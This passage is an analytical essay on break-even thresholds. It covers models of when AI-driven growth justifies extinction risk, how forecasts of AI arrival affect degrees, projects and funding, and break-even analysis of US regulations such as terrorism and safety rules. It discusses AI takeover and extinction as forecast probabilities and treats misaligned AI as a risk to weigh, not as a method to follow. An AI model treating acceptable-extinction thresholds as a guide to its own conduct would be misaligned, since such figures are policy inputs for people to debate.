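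Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. They say they start from today's level but don't give the number. Their published thresholds match a starting value of about 47,000, which looks like a rich country's yearly consumption in dollars with a survival minimum of one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people who consume that much already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility. With that starting value, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 47,000 years at 2, far more than any government values it.

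Lowering the starting value until a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, gives very different thresholds.

| Risk aversion | Published threshold | With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Risk aversion still matters a great deal, but the break-even extinction risk no longer falls far below 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer risk-aversion values above 1 because most empirical estimates are in that range. Those estimates mainly describe how individuals treat changes in their own consumption, and Growiec and Prettner warn that they may not apply to humanity's attitude to extinction.

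The model's comparison also omits an attractive future that Growiec and Prettner themselves list, in which powerful AI speeds up growth somewhat, people stay in charge, and AI poses no extinction risk. If that future is achievable, W0 is too low and every threshold in the table is too high.

### Delayed extinction and willingness to pay

Growiec and Prettner also ask how long extinction would have to be delayed after a takeover for the takeover to be worthwhile, if extinction were certain to happen eventually. With 3 percent discounting, 30 percent growth and a risk aversion of 1.5, the break-even delay is 196 years. With a risk aversion of 1, it is 42 years.

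A planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year would refuse a 0.3 percent chance of extinction now but accept certain extinction in two centuries. These choices are consistent because everything after year 196 has only 0.28 percent of the weight of the whole future, which is also the highest immediate risk the planner would accept. Anyone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people born today should reject both the discount rate and the 196-year date. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does, would bring the date forward to about year 63.

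If AI development can't be stopped, the planner might instead pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption people should be willing to give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. At a risk aversion of 1, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 percent of consumption. Removing a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, would be worth about 25 percent.

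These shares are less painful than they sound, because the planner expects consumption to grow by 30 percent a year. People who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but their calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk entirely, so it can't show how much the next billion dollars would reduce it.

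### Where the thresholds meet the forecasts

These thresholds apply to the risk if people build the AI, but most published forecasts also allow for the chance that nobody does. Growiec and Prettner give the example of someone who assigns even odds to each of four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they aren't, it goes wrong later and can't be corrected. This person's probability of doom is 19 percent overall, but 75 percent once AI has taken over. The 45 percent threshold for a risk aversion of 1 applies to the second figure, which is above it, even though the overall figure is below it.

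The earlier forecasts for 2100 need the same kind of adjustment. If there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds advanced AI by then, and all the risk comes from building it, each forecast should be divided by 0.8. That gives about 0.15 percent for the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, 0.5 percent for superforecasters, 4 percent for AI experts and 25 percent for the worried group. The table shows which of these adjusted forecasts would favour building. (The sceptical and worried groups were forecasting existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, so the comparison is approximate.)

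| What the decision-maker assumes | Threshold | Forecasts that favour building |
|---|---|---|
| Only present people count, and success gives them 1,400 years | 97% | All four |
| The same, with 3 percent discounting | 44% | All four |
| Success gives present people 20 extra years | 33% | All four |
| Only income matters, risk aversion is 1.5, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | 16% | All but the worried group's |
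| Humanity would last 10,000 years, and later generations gain nothing from AI | 12% | All but the worried group's |
| Only income matters, risk aversion is 2, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | 8% | All but the worried group's |
| Growiec and Prettner's inputs, with a risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | Only the sceptics' |
| Growiec and Prettner's inputs, with a risk aversion of 2 | 0.001% | None |

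A more precise forecast is unlikely to change the decision at either end of the table. At a threshold of 97 percent, only someone almost certain of extinction should refuse to build. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his pessimism, might not qualify, since Growiec and Prettner list his estimate only as above 95 percent. At a threshold of 0.001 percent, even sceptics of AI risk would have to lower their estimates by a factor of more than 100 before building was worthwhile. Anyone with such an extreme threshold would do better to check the values behind it, such as how much a year of life is worth.

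Forecasts matter most for people with thresholds between about 8 and 16 percent, because the AI experts' 4 percent is below those thresholds and the worried group's 25 percent is above them. In the income model, these thresholds correspond to a risk aversion between 1.5 and 2 and an ordinary value of life. At a risk aversion of 1, the threshold is 59 percent, so building is worthwhile under both forecasts. A decision-maker who doesn't know whether their risk aversion is nearer 1 or 2 therefore can't yet tell whether resolving the dispute between the two groups would change their choice.

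## The arrival date at which near-term work beats long-term work

People who want AI to go well also have to decide how to use the years before it arrives. Near-term work, such as lobbying this year or testing today's models, brings benefits right away. Long-term work, such as taking a degree, saving money or building an institution, brings benefits only after a delay, and AI may arrive first. The threshold is the arrival date after which long-term work becomes the better choice.

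### A two-year degree

Suppose a student can start work now or train for m years first. Training raises the student's yearly output by a fraction k, and work counts only until AI arrives, T years from now. Measured in years of untrained work, the two choices are worth:

Start now: T

Train first: (T − m) × (1 + k)

These are equal when

T* = m(1 + k)/k

so training pays only if AI arrives after T* years.

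*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post on the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a student who could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree would make each later year of work 40 percent more valuable. With m = 2 and k = 0.4, the break-even time T* is 7 years. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the student gets either seven years of ordinary work or five years at 1.4 times the value, which are worth the same.

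The threshold rises quickly as the benefit of training shrinks. A degree that doubles output takes four years to break even, one that adds 20 percent takes 12, and one that adds 10 percent takes 22. A student who doesn't know whether a degree would add 20 or 40 percent should probably ask some graduates how much theirs helped before reading more AI forecasts.

### Why a median date isn't enough

Two students with the same median forecast can have good reasons to choose differently, so comparing the threshold with the median is not enough to decide. If AI arrives in T years, after graduation, the degree's net gain is 0.4T − 2.8 years of work. This gain is zero at 7 years and grows the later AI arrives.

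One student thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 7 or 20 years. The degree would lose this student 1.6 years of work in the first case, break even in the second and gain 5.2 years in the third, for an average gain of 1.2 years. Another student thinks 1, 7 and 8 years are equally likely. This student's median is also 7 years, but the degree would lose them an average of 0.2 years of work.

The first student's choice to take the degree depends on its benefit lasting. In tlevin's example, the benefit ends after 2036, when the rest of a person's record matters more than the degree. With that limit, the degree adds at most 1.2 years of work, however late AI comes, and could lose as much as 2 years if AI arrives at graduation. The first student would then lose 0.13 years on average, so this student should skip the degree too.

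In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their forecast for transformative AI over a wide range of years. He defines the term loosely, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median arrival date is 2038, with a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100.

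When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people who expect AI to arrive early, had a broad forecast. He gave a 28 percent chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all mental tasks would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later.

The table applies both forecasts to the degree. It spreads each term's probability evenly over the term, starts counting in 2027, and fills the gaps in Ord's forecast by linear interpolation.

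| Period | Effect of the degree on yearly output | Average chance AI hasn't arrived, Kokotajlo | Average chance AI hasn't arrived, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | −1 | 86% | 95% |
| 2029–2032 | +0.4 | 55% | 80% |
| 2033–2036 | +0.4 | 31% | 63% |
| Net effect, in years of work | | −0.36 | +0.39 |

A student who agrees with Kokotajlo should take the job, and one who agrees with Ord should take the degree. But either would lose less than five months' worth of entry-level work by following the other's forecast. The November forecast from Kokotajlo's group gives roughly even odds of such an AI before 2028, which would make the degree a much worse choice.

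### Decision importance

These calculations treat the arrival date as a deadline after which work has no value. In tlevin's view, a student should ask when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. People have probably already made some of them. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and if we survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use what they have built.

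For the weights, tlevin relies on Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gives roughly a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. But in conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt put only about 15 percent of decision importance before 2029, with 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. So a person can expect AI research to be automated soon and still think most of the important decisions are years away.

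With these weights, the degree gives up the 15 points before 2029 and adds 0.4 × 45, or 18 points, in the eight years after that, so it wins by only 3 points. That lead would disappear if the share before 2029 were 17.5 percent instead of 15, with the other shares reduced in proportion.

### Leverage

The choice depends on leverage as well as importance, because a person's work may do more good in some periods than in others. Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if AI arrives in a given period. *Timelines to what?* sets leverage at 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and one-third after that. tlevin calls the product of importance and leverage the DIAL distribution ("decision importance, adjusted for leverage").

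| Period | Importance | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Value without the degree | Value with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 | 103 | 76 |

The degree now loses about a quarter of the total value. The combined weights, rescaled to add up to 100, are about 44, 24, 19 and 13, so the two years of study fall in the most valuable period.

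The leverage figures are weak because they are crudely adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff. The post says they may be "totally wrong". But the student can choose without knowing whether leverage before 2029 is really 3. If it is ℓ times the leverage of 2029–2036, the degree gives up 15ℓ points and gains 18, so it is the worse choice whenever ℓ is more than 1.2, which is less than half the estimate of 3.

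But the figure of 1.2 depends on other simplifications in the example, and the table shows how it changes when they are varied one at a time.

| Change to the example | Leverage above which the job is better |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| A fifth of the importance before 2029 falls in 2026, before the degree starts | 1.5 |
| The degree's benefit lasts beyond 2036 | 1.6 |
| The degree doubles yearly output | 3 |
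| Two years in the job would themselves raise output by 10 percent | 0.9 |

I worry more about whether the last row is realistic than about its arithmetic, because people usually learn something in their first two years at work.

If they learn enough to raise their output by 7 percent, the degree has no advantage even when leverage is the same in every period.

### Whether work does more good if AI comes early

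The student therefore needs to judge whether leverage before 2029 is clearly higher than leverage later. Greenblatt argues that it is, for several reasons:

- Few people work on the problem now, and many more will if AI takes longer.
- It is easier to aim the work, because less will have changed by the time AI arrives.
- A world where AI comes soon is more dangerous, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater.
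- People think more clearly about concrete, immediate problems than about distant ones.

He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. Someone who plans for 2040 may have nothing ready if AI arrives in 2028.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, disputes the general claim. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later automation gives people who care about AI safety more time to raise money, recruit staff and learn which problems matter. Progress after automation would probably also be slower, which would give governments more warning and might let safety groups use large numbers of AI workers that are still under control.

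Forethought also points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future in each case, assuming no takeover. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious failures in how those people reflect and cooperate.

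| AI research fully automated by | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) Early arrival scores badly mainly because a few people could seize power, and late arrival scores badly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

The researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but this doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on ratios. By Mia's figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29 percent more than work aimed at 2035 to do equal good, and by Will's, 54 percent more. Forethought calls this a rough note and says that the same exercise on another day could easily have favoured 2027.

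These figures can be combined with the student's threshold, although the periods match only loosely. If the future is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much when AI comes later, early work has to remove about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much risk as later work for the job to beat the degree. A threefold advantage would still be enough.

A new graduate may not have such an advantage. Forethought thinks early arrival offers the highest leverage to researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once. An entry-level employee may spend much of 2027 learning how the organisation works. For funders, Forethought thinks leverage is highest if arrival comes in about 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly.

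Forethought tentatively favours 2045 for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups. That work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought considers more likely if AI comes late. A student headed for such work may well have leverage below 1.2 before 2029, in which case they should take the degree.

### Projects that take years to pay off

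Many long-term projects produce nothing if AI arrives before they are finished. Suppose the chance of that is p. A near-term project is worth 1 if AI comes later and ℓ if it comes first, because of its leverage. A long-term project is worth M if AI comes later and nothing otherwise. The long-term project is better when

M > 1 + ℓp/(1 − p)

The table shows how many times better the long-term project has to be.

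| Chance that AI arrives first | Equal leverage | Threefold leverage if AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 8 |

Ord applies the simplest version of this analysis to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He wasn't sure he should start *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AI might come too soon, but he is glad he wrote it.

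He recognises that near-term work has extra value while the field is neglected, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for AI, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. If he is right about that, the table supports him. A project three times as good as the alternative easily remains the better choice at a 20 percent chance of early arrival, but at a 50 percent chance it does so only if leverage is equal.

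His examples of successful long-term projects are impressive but selective. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Someone planning a new organisation should estimate M from all new organisations, including those that close after two years.

When Ord first wrote about this problem, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), AI seemed much further off, and he assumed it would take about 25 to 35 years to reach human level. At that distance people are "nearsighted" about which risks will matter and how to reduce them, so direct research may turn out to be useless. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

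Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Ord lists four:

- Course setting, or finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, saves more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement, such as education, leaves more years in which to use the new skills.
- Growth, through investment or recruitment, has longer to compound.
- Research that must go through many stages in order needs an early start, though Ord was least sure about this one.

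He thought that using labour for growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value, and that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours of later work. With M at 10 and threefold leverage, the formula favours growth unless the chance that AI arrives first is above 75 percent. With M at 100, that threshold rises to 97 percent. Hardly anyone is that sure of early arrival, so a person who believes in the hundredfold return can choose recruiting without consulting the forecasts. Checking the return is therefore more useful, especially since it may have fallen now that the people easiest to interest have had a decade to join.

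Ord expected the best advice to shift over the decades from movement building towards specialist technical work. The case for technical work gets stronger as the wait gets shorter, because people can see the problem more clearly and growth has less time to compound. Ord assumed that ordinary investments grow by a few percent a year, a rate at which money takes two or three decades to double its buying power.

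### How fast a funder should spend

A funder chooses each year whether to spend money now or save it for later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021), an early mathematical treatment of this choice, found that under plausible assumptions, the sooner AI is likely to arrive, the faster funders should spend on safety research.

A more detailed model from December 2022 estimated how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong date. It compared two forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The short-timeline forecast had a median of 2027, with a 25 percent chance by 2025 and 75 percent by 2030. The medium-timeline forecast had a median of 2039, with a 25 percent chance by 2030 and 75 percent by 2060.

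For each forecast, the modeller calculated the best schedule of yearly spending on research and on influence (the ability to get safety ideas adopted), and then tested that schedule against the other forecast. The score is the probability that AGI goes well, with later success discounted. These results are for medium difficulty, where AGI would have had a 10 percent chance of going well if it had arrived immediately.

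| Spending schedule | Score if the short forecast is right | Score if the medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who is sure of the medium forecast and wrong can raise the score from 0.178 to 0.213 by switching schedules, a gain of 20 percent. One who is sure of the short forecast and wrong can raise it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35 percent. (The write-up's summary gives 40 percent for the first switch and 20 percent for the second. It seems to have the two the wrong way round, since the scores match the figures in the body.)

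In a second version, the funder builds up staff and skills instead of money, and the worst error is again to rush when there was time. Switching to the right schedule in that case raises the score by nearly half, from 0.148 to 0.217. A group that works at full capacity for an early date gives up years of growth that it can't recover when the date passes.

Given the four scores in the table, a funder who had to choose one of the two schedules would do better with the faster one only if they were more than 56 percent confident in the short forecast. If the two forecasts were equally likely, learning which is right would raise the expected score from 0.175 to 0.193, about 10 percent.

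Real funders can choose schedules between the two, and the modeller found that they gain little or nothing from changing course when their confidence moves by less than 10 percentage points. Small errors also did almost no harm in the earlier example of a divided budget. Funders who are confident but mistaken benefit most from a forecast, though they are also the least likely to ask for one.

All the inputs were the modeller's guesses, and several are now out of date. The short forecast included a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2025, but that year passed without it, unless one counts today's systems as AGI. Leading forecasters still disagree, so the choice of schedule still matters. In March 2026 Ord reported median forecasts of 2030 from Kokotajlo and 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, though the milestones differed slightly. Their forecasts had moved closer together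 since 2023.

In 2022 the modeller thought that actual spending was well below the best rate even for the medium forecast, so funders should spend faster whichever forecast they believed. That advice is less secure now, because Forethought expects that if AI arrives soon, the AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but short of skilled people. It doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. If Forethought is right, extra money spent in a rush does less good, and funders lose less by spending slowly.

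Growth also favours saving. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If early and late arrival are equally likely and leverage is three times as high for early arrival, a saved dollar has to quadruple before it does as much good as a dollar spent now. That takes between 14 and 15 years at 10 percent growth, but only about 6 at 25 percent. A single donor's savings may grow more slowly, since the community's figures include new members. A grant made today can also grow in value if it builds an organisation that can use much larger sums later.

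### Spreading work across arrival dates

A community can divide its effort between near-term and long-term work instead of betting on one arrival date. Suppose near-term work helps only if AI arrives early, long-term work helps only if it arrives late, and the benefit of each rises with the square root of the effort. If p is the chance of early arrival, putting all the effort into near-term work gives an expected benefit of p, putting it all into long-term work gives 1 − p, and dividing it equally gives about 0.71 whatever p is.

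With only the first two options, the threshold is 50 percent, and a forecast that moves from 45 to 55 percent reverses the programme. If the equal split is also available, it is the best choice for any forecast from 29 to 71 percent, a range that includes most of the forecasts people argue about. A community that could choose any division would adjust a little within that range, but by keeping the equal split it would lose only about 2 percent of the value at p = 60 percent and 7 percent at p = 70 percent.

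The equal split is best over a wide region only because returns diminish. If each extra worker did as much good as the last, the equal split would be worth 0.5 and would never beat the better of the other two options. Returns are often roughly constant over one person's career, so a single student can sensibly commit to one kind of work while the community as a whole divides its effort.

How to divide the work depends on how quickly returns diminish. If doubling the people on a problem always adds the same amount of value, effort should match the weights of 44, 24, 19 and 13. tlevin suspects the AI safety field's present effort is already fairly close to those weights. With square-root returns, the period before 2029 should get about 64 percent of the effort.

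Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety professionals, by contrast, neglect work that needs five or more years, though he admits that nobody can easily see everything the field is working on. Greenblatt thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. A count of who is working on what would help settle this disagreement, and would be much easier to produce than a reliable arrival date.

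Some near-term actions also do harm if AI comes late, which a simple division of effort leaves out. Ord warns against statements that will discredit the field if AI is slow to arrive. Suppose an advocate is considering telling the public that AI will transform the world before 2029, and being wrong would do half as much harm as being right would do good. The statement is then worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds one-third. Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay put that chance at 28 percent, so even he should have held back at the time, although his group's November forecast might have changed the answer.

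Long-term work can also fail because the world of 2035 may look very different. Ord expects that the leading companies and core techniques may have changed by then, that China may make its own advanced chips, and that unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. Anyone designing research for that world has to guess at all of this. tlevin points out that a master's degree is more flexible, since a graduate can apply it to whatever the problem turns out to be. Between two long-term projects with the same expected payoff date, the one that depends on fewer guesses about 2035 is usually safer.

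## Break-even analysis when a regulation's benefits cannot be quantified

Unlike students and donors, regulators sometimes can't even guess what each option is worth. They may know that a rule will cost $200 million a year and make a terrorist attack less likely, but have no idea how much less likely. They can still calculate the rule's break-even value and judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible.

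### Solving for the missing value

Suppose a regulation would bring $60 million in benefits and cost $55 million, but would also kill 1,000 sea otters, whose dollar value is unknown. Leaving out the otters, the regulation has a net benefit of $5 million. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a break-even value of $5,000 per otter. Regulators should adopt the rule only if an otter is worth less than that.

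The US Department of Justice did the same calculation for a rule that gives wheelchair users more room in public toilets. For toilets with outward-opening doors, the costs exceeded the monetized benefits by about $32.6 million a year. The department expected disabled people to use these toilets 677 million times a year, so the requirement would break even if they valued the extra safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. Toilets with inward-opening doors cost more to alter and would have far fewer users, so their break-even value was about $2.20 a visit.

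Both figures sound small, partly because they are amounts per use. The law professor Cass Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, approves of the department's method but warns against dividing a cost into such small units. Someone who used one of the more expensive toilets twice a day for 300 working days would have to value it at $1,320 a year, and many people would hesitate at that sum.

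### The official guidance

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis in a document called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB asks for a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis whenever the effects an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The agency should work out how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs would need to be, before the rule's net benefit falls to zero.

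OMB also recommends looking for "switch points", its name for the thresholds of uncertain inputs. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, it requires a formal analysis of the probabilities as well.

In April 2023 the Biden administration published a draft revision of OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) to reflect newer work in economics and other sciences. The proposed changes covered unquantified impacts and uncertainty, among other topics, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. OMB issued the final version on 9 November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the final version set the default discount rate at 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in the draft.

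The agencies that wrote most of the rules described below used a discount rate of 7 percent. At that rate, preventing a $1 billion loss 50 years from now is worth $34 million today, compared with $372 million at 2 percent.

The revision lasted less than 15 months. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. *Guidance Is Not Enough* confirms that the administration rescinded the revision that month, so the 2003 wording on break-even analysis applies again.

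However, breaking even is no longer enough to get most new rules adopted. Under the same order, an agency that proposes a regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prevents it. The order also caps the total cost of new regulations, whatever their benefits. It exempts homeland-security regulations, including terrorism rules.

Agencies may soon face more unpriced benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting certain air pollution while it considered other techniques. Its reason, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), was that the old figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. The agency will still estimate the emissions its rules prevent, so an analyst could divide a rule's cost by that estimate and ask whether avoiding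 a tonne of pollution is worth that much.

### Why the method needs a bound

From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He wants agencies to use break-even analysis with more discipline, and he mainly argues that it helps most when the agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing quantity. The agency should go ahead if the benefit is certainly larger than the cost, and should not if the benefit is certainly smaller. When the cost falls between the two bounds, the agency needs at least a rough expected value.

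Sunstein gives the example of a clean-water rule that costs $200 million and has only ecological benefits. If it slightly improves 20 small ponds that few people visit, the cost is $10 million a pond, which would be hard to defend. If it greatly improves 200,000 bodies of water, some of them large, the cost is $1,000 each, and the rule looks reasonable. The agency has no price for clean water in either case, but knowing how many bodies of water the rule would improve makes the decision much easier.

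When an agency has no direct bound, Sunstein suggests comparing the missing benefit with one that regulators have already priced. He thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a human life, which regulators then valued at about $9 million. That is a sensible upper bound, but it is 1,800 times the break-even value, so it doesn't help with the otter example. A lower bound above $5,000 would settle the question. For instance, if losing the otters would cost local tour operators more than $5 million in profits, the regulation fails without anyone having to value an otter's life in itself.

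Break-even analysis is harder for financial rules. Sunstein imagines a rule to prevent a financial meltdown that would cost between $300 million and $5 billion. He reports that estimates of the damage from a meltdown range from $150 billion to $3 trillion, or even $51 trillion. The table shows how much the rule would have to lower the probability of a meltdown to break even, over the period that its cost covers.

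| Cost of the rule | Meltdown costs $150 billion | Meltdown costs $3 trillion | Meltdown costs $51 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| $5 billion | 1 in 30 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 10,200 |

(The 2014 draft of Sunstein's article says that a reduction of 1 percent would be enough even with the highest cost and the smallest loss. In fact 1 percent of $150 billion is $1.5 billion, well short of $5 billion.)

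Sunstein recognises that 1 in 30 is a lot to expect of a single rule. The other figure, 1 in 170,000, is so small that almost any sensible rule might achieve it. He accepts that regulators may sometimes know too little for any form of break-even analysis to work. They can still publish what he calls a conditional justification, which states what would have to be true for the benefits to cover the costs. Others can then check those assumptions, and regulators can revisit them when they know more.

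### The value of a statistical life

The $9 million figure that Sunstein uses for comparisons is the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people are each willing to pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent an average of one death.

Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. This evidence is noisy because a car worker choosing between factories may not know which one is more dangerous. Homeland-security and transport officials were using a figure of $6 million in 2011, and the Transportation Department had raised its figure to about $9 million by 2014. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, one of OMB's peer reviewers in 2023, recommended updating the procedures for estimating the figure.

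Assigning a higher dollar value to each life saved makes a safety rule easier to justify. In 2014 the Transportation Department required new vehicles to have rear-view cameras, although the benefits it had priced fell short of the costs by roughly $200 million. Many of the people killed by reversing drivers are very young children, sometimes the driver's own. The department mentioned this but didn't calculate how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth to cover the shortfall.

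Sunstein tries to fill that gap. He cites research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, which would add $45 million to the benefits. He then supposes that easier driving and parking are worth at least $30 a car. In the draft, he multiplies this by 60,000 cars and gets $180 million, but the correct figure is $1.8 million. The argument works only if about 6 million cars would otherwise lack cameras. With 60,000 cars, each owner would have to value easier driving and parking at about $2,600 to cover the rest of the shortfall.

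### What past rules had to achieve

Sunstein's appendix lists many rules for which agencies had published a break-even figure. The table gives six of them.

| Rule | Cost | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Prison rape standards (2012) | $468.5 million a year | 1,671 fewer victims a year |
| Ban on hand-held phones for drivers of commercial vehicles (2011) | $12.1 million a year | Two fewer deaths a year |
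| Calorie labels on restaurant menus (2011 proposal) | $34.9–130.1 million a year | 0.06% of obese adults eat 100 fewer calories a week |
| Calorie labels on vending machines (2011 proposal) | $24.5 million a year | 0.02% of obese adults do the same |
| Training for railway safety staff (2012 proposal) | $64.1 million over 20 years | 7% fewer accidents caused by human error |
| Safer loading of tank trucks carrying hazardous materials (2011 proposal) | $3.5 million a year | About 40% fewer incidents |

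The Justice Department valued preventing the most serious kind of abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for an adult victim and $675,000 for a juvenile. At those values, the prison standards had to reduce the number of victims by less than 1 percent to break even. If the figures were ten times too high, preventing one case in ten would still be more than enough, so the justification for the rule doesn't depend much on the exact values. Sunstein still thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases.

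The tank-truck proposal has no such margin. If 40 percent fewer incidents would save $3.5 million a year, all the incidents together cost about $8.8 million a year. A 30 percent reduction would therefore leave the rule's benefits about $900,000 a year below its costs. The agency called 40 percent "a reasonable assumption", citing available literature and expert judgement. But the rule only just breaks even at that figure, so a reader would want strong evidence for it.

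### Rules against terrorism

Terrorism rules suit the method because an agency can estimate the loss from an attack but can rarely say how many attacks a rule would prevent. If an attack causes a loss L and the rule costs C a year, the rule must prevent C/L attacks a year to break even. Sunstein's appendix gives both quantities for two proposals.

| Proposal | Annual cost | Assumed loss per attack | Must prevent one attack every |
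|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard, electronic readers for transport workers' identity cards (2013) | $26.5 million | $3.47 billion | 130.9 years |
| Department of Homeland Security, controls on sales of ammonium nitrate (2011) | $95.5 million | $1.35 billion | 14.1 years |

Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that can also be used to make bombs. The department based its loss estimate on the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. At $6 million a life, the deaths account for about $1 billion of the estimate, and direct costs such as replacing the building make up the rest.

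Both inputs could easily have been different. The department estimated the ten-year cost at between $300 million and $1.04 billion, so to break even the rule would have to prevent one attack about every 32 years at the low end and one every 9 years at the high end. Valuing each life at $9 million instead of $6 million changes the central figure from 14.1 years to about 19.

The more important question is how often such attacks would happen without the rule. If a is the number of attacks a year and r is the fraction that the rule stops, then breaking even requires

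r = C / (a × L)

For the fertiliser rule, r is 35 percent if there would otherwise be an attack every 5 years and 71 percent if there would be one every 10. The department proposed the rule 16 years after the Oklahoma City bombing. At one attack every 16 years, r is 113 percent, so even a perfect rule would cost more than it saved. One bombing is very weak evidence of a rate, and the calculation leaves out smaller attacks and wider economic damage. Still, describing the break-even point as one attack every 14.1 years makes it sound much easier to reach than saying that the rule would have to prevent more attacks than the country has been having.

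A rule's benefit is also smaller if attackers switch to a different explosive, because society then avoids only the difference in losses between the two attacks.

The Coast Guard's proposal had a more favorable break-even figure but described it in a way that could mislead. It said the rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the likelihood of a successful attack by more than 1 percent each year, which has to mean one percentage point. If the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year, cutting it by 1 percent, to 1.98 percent, saves only about $700,000 a year on average. The card readers would have to stop 38 percent of attacks to cover their $26.5 million cost.

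The choice of losses to include can also push the result the other way. The Transportation Security Administration counted only casualties and lost aircraft when it analyzed a 2011 rule on screening air cargo, which cost $178.1 million a year. At $6 million a life, an attack that killed 200 people would cost $1.2 billion, not counting the aircraft, so the rule would have to prevent about one such attack every seven years to break even. If the analysis included damage to airlines and the wider economy, the rule would have to prevent fewer attacks, perhaps far fewer.

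### Posner's inverse method

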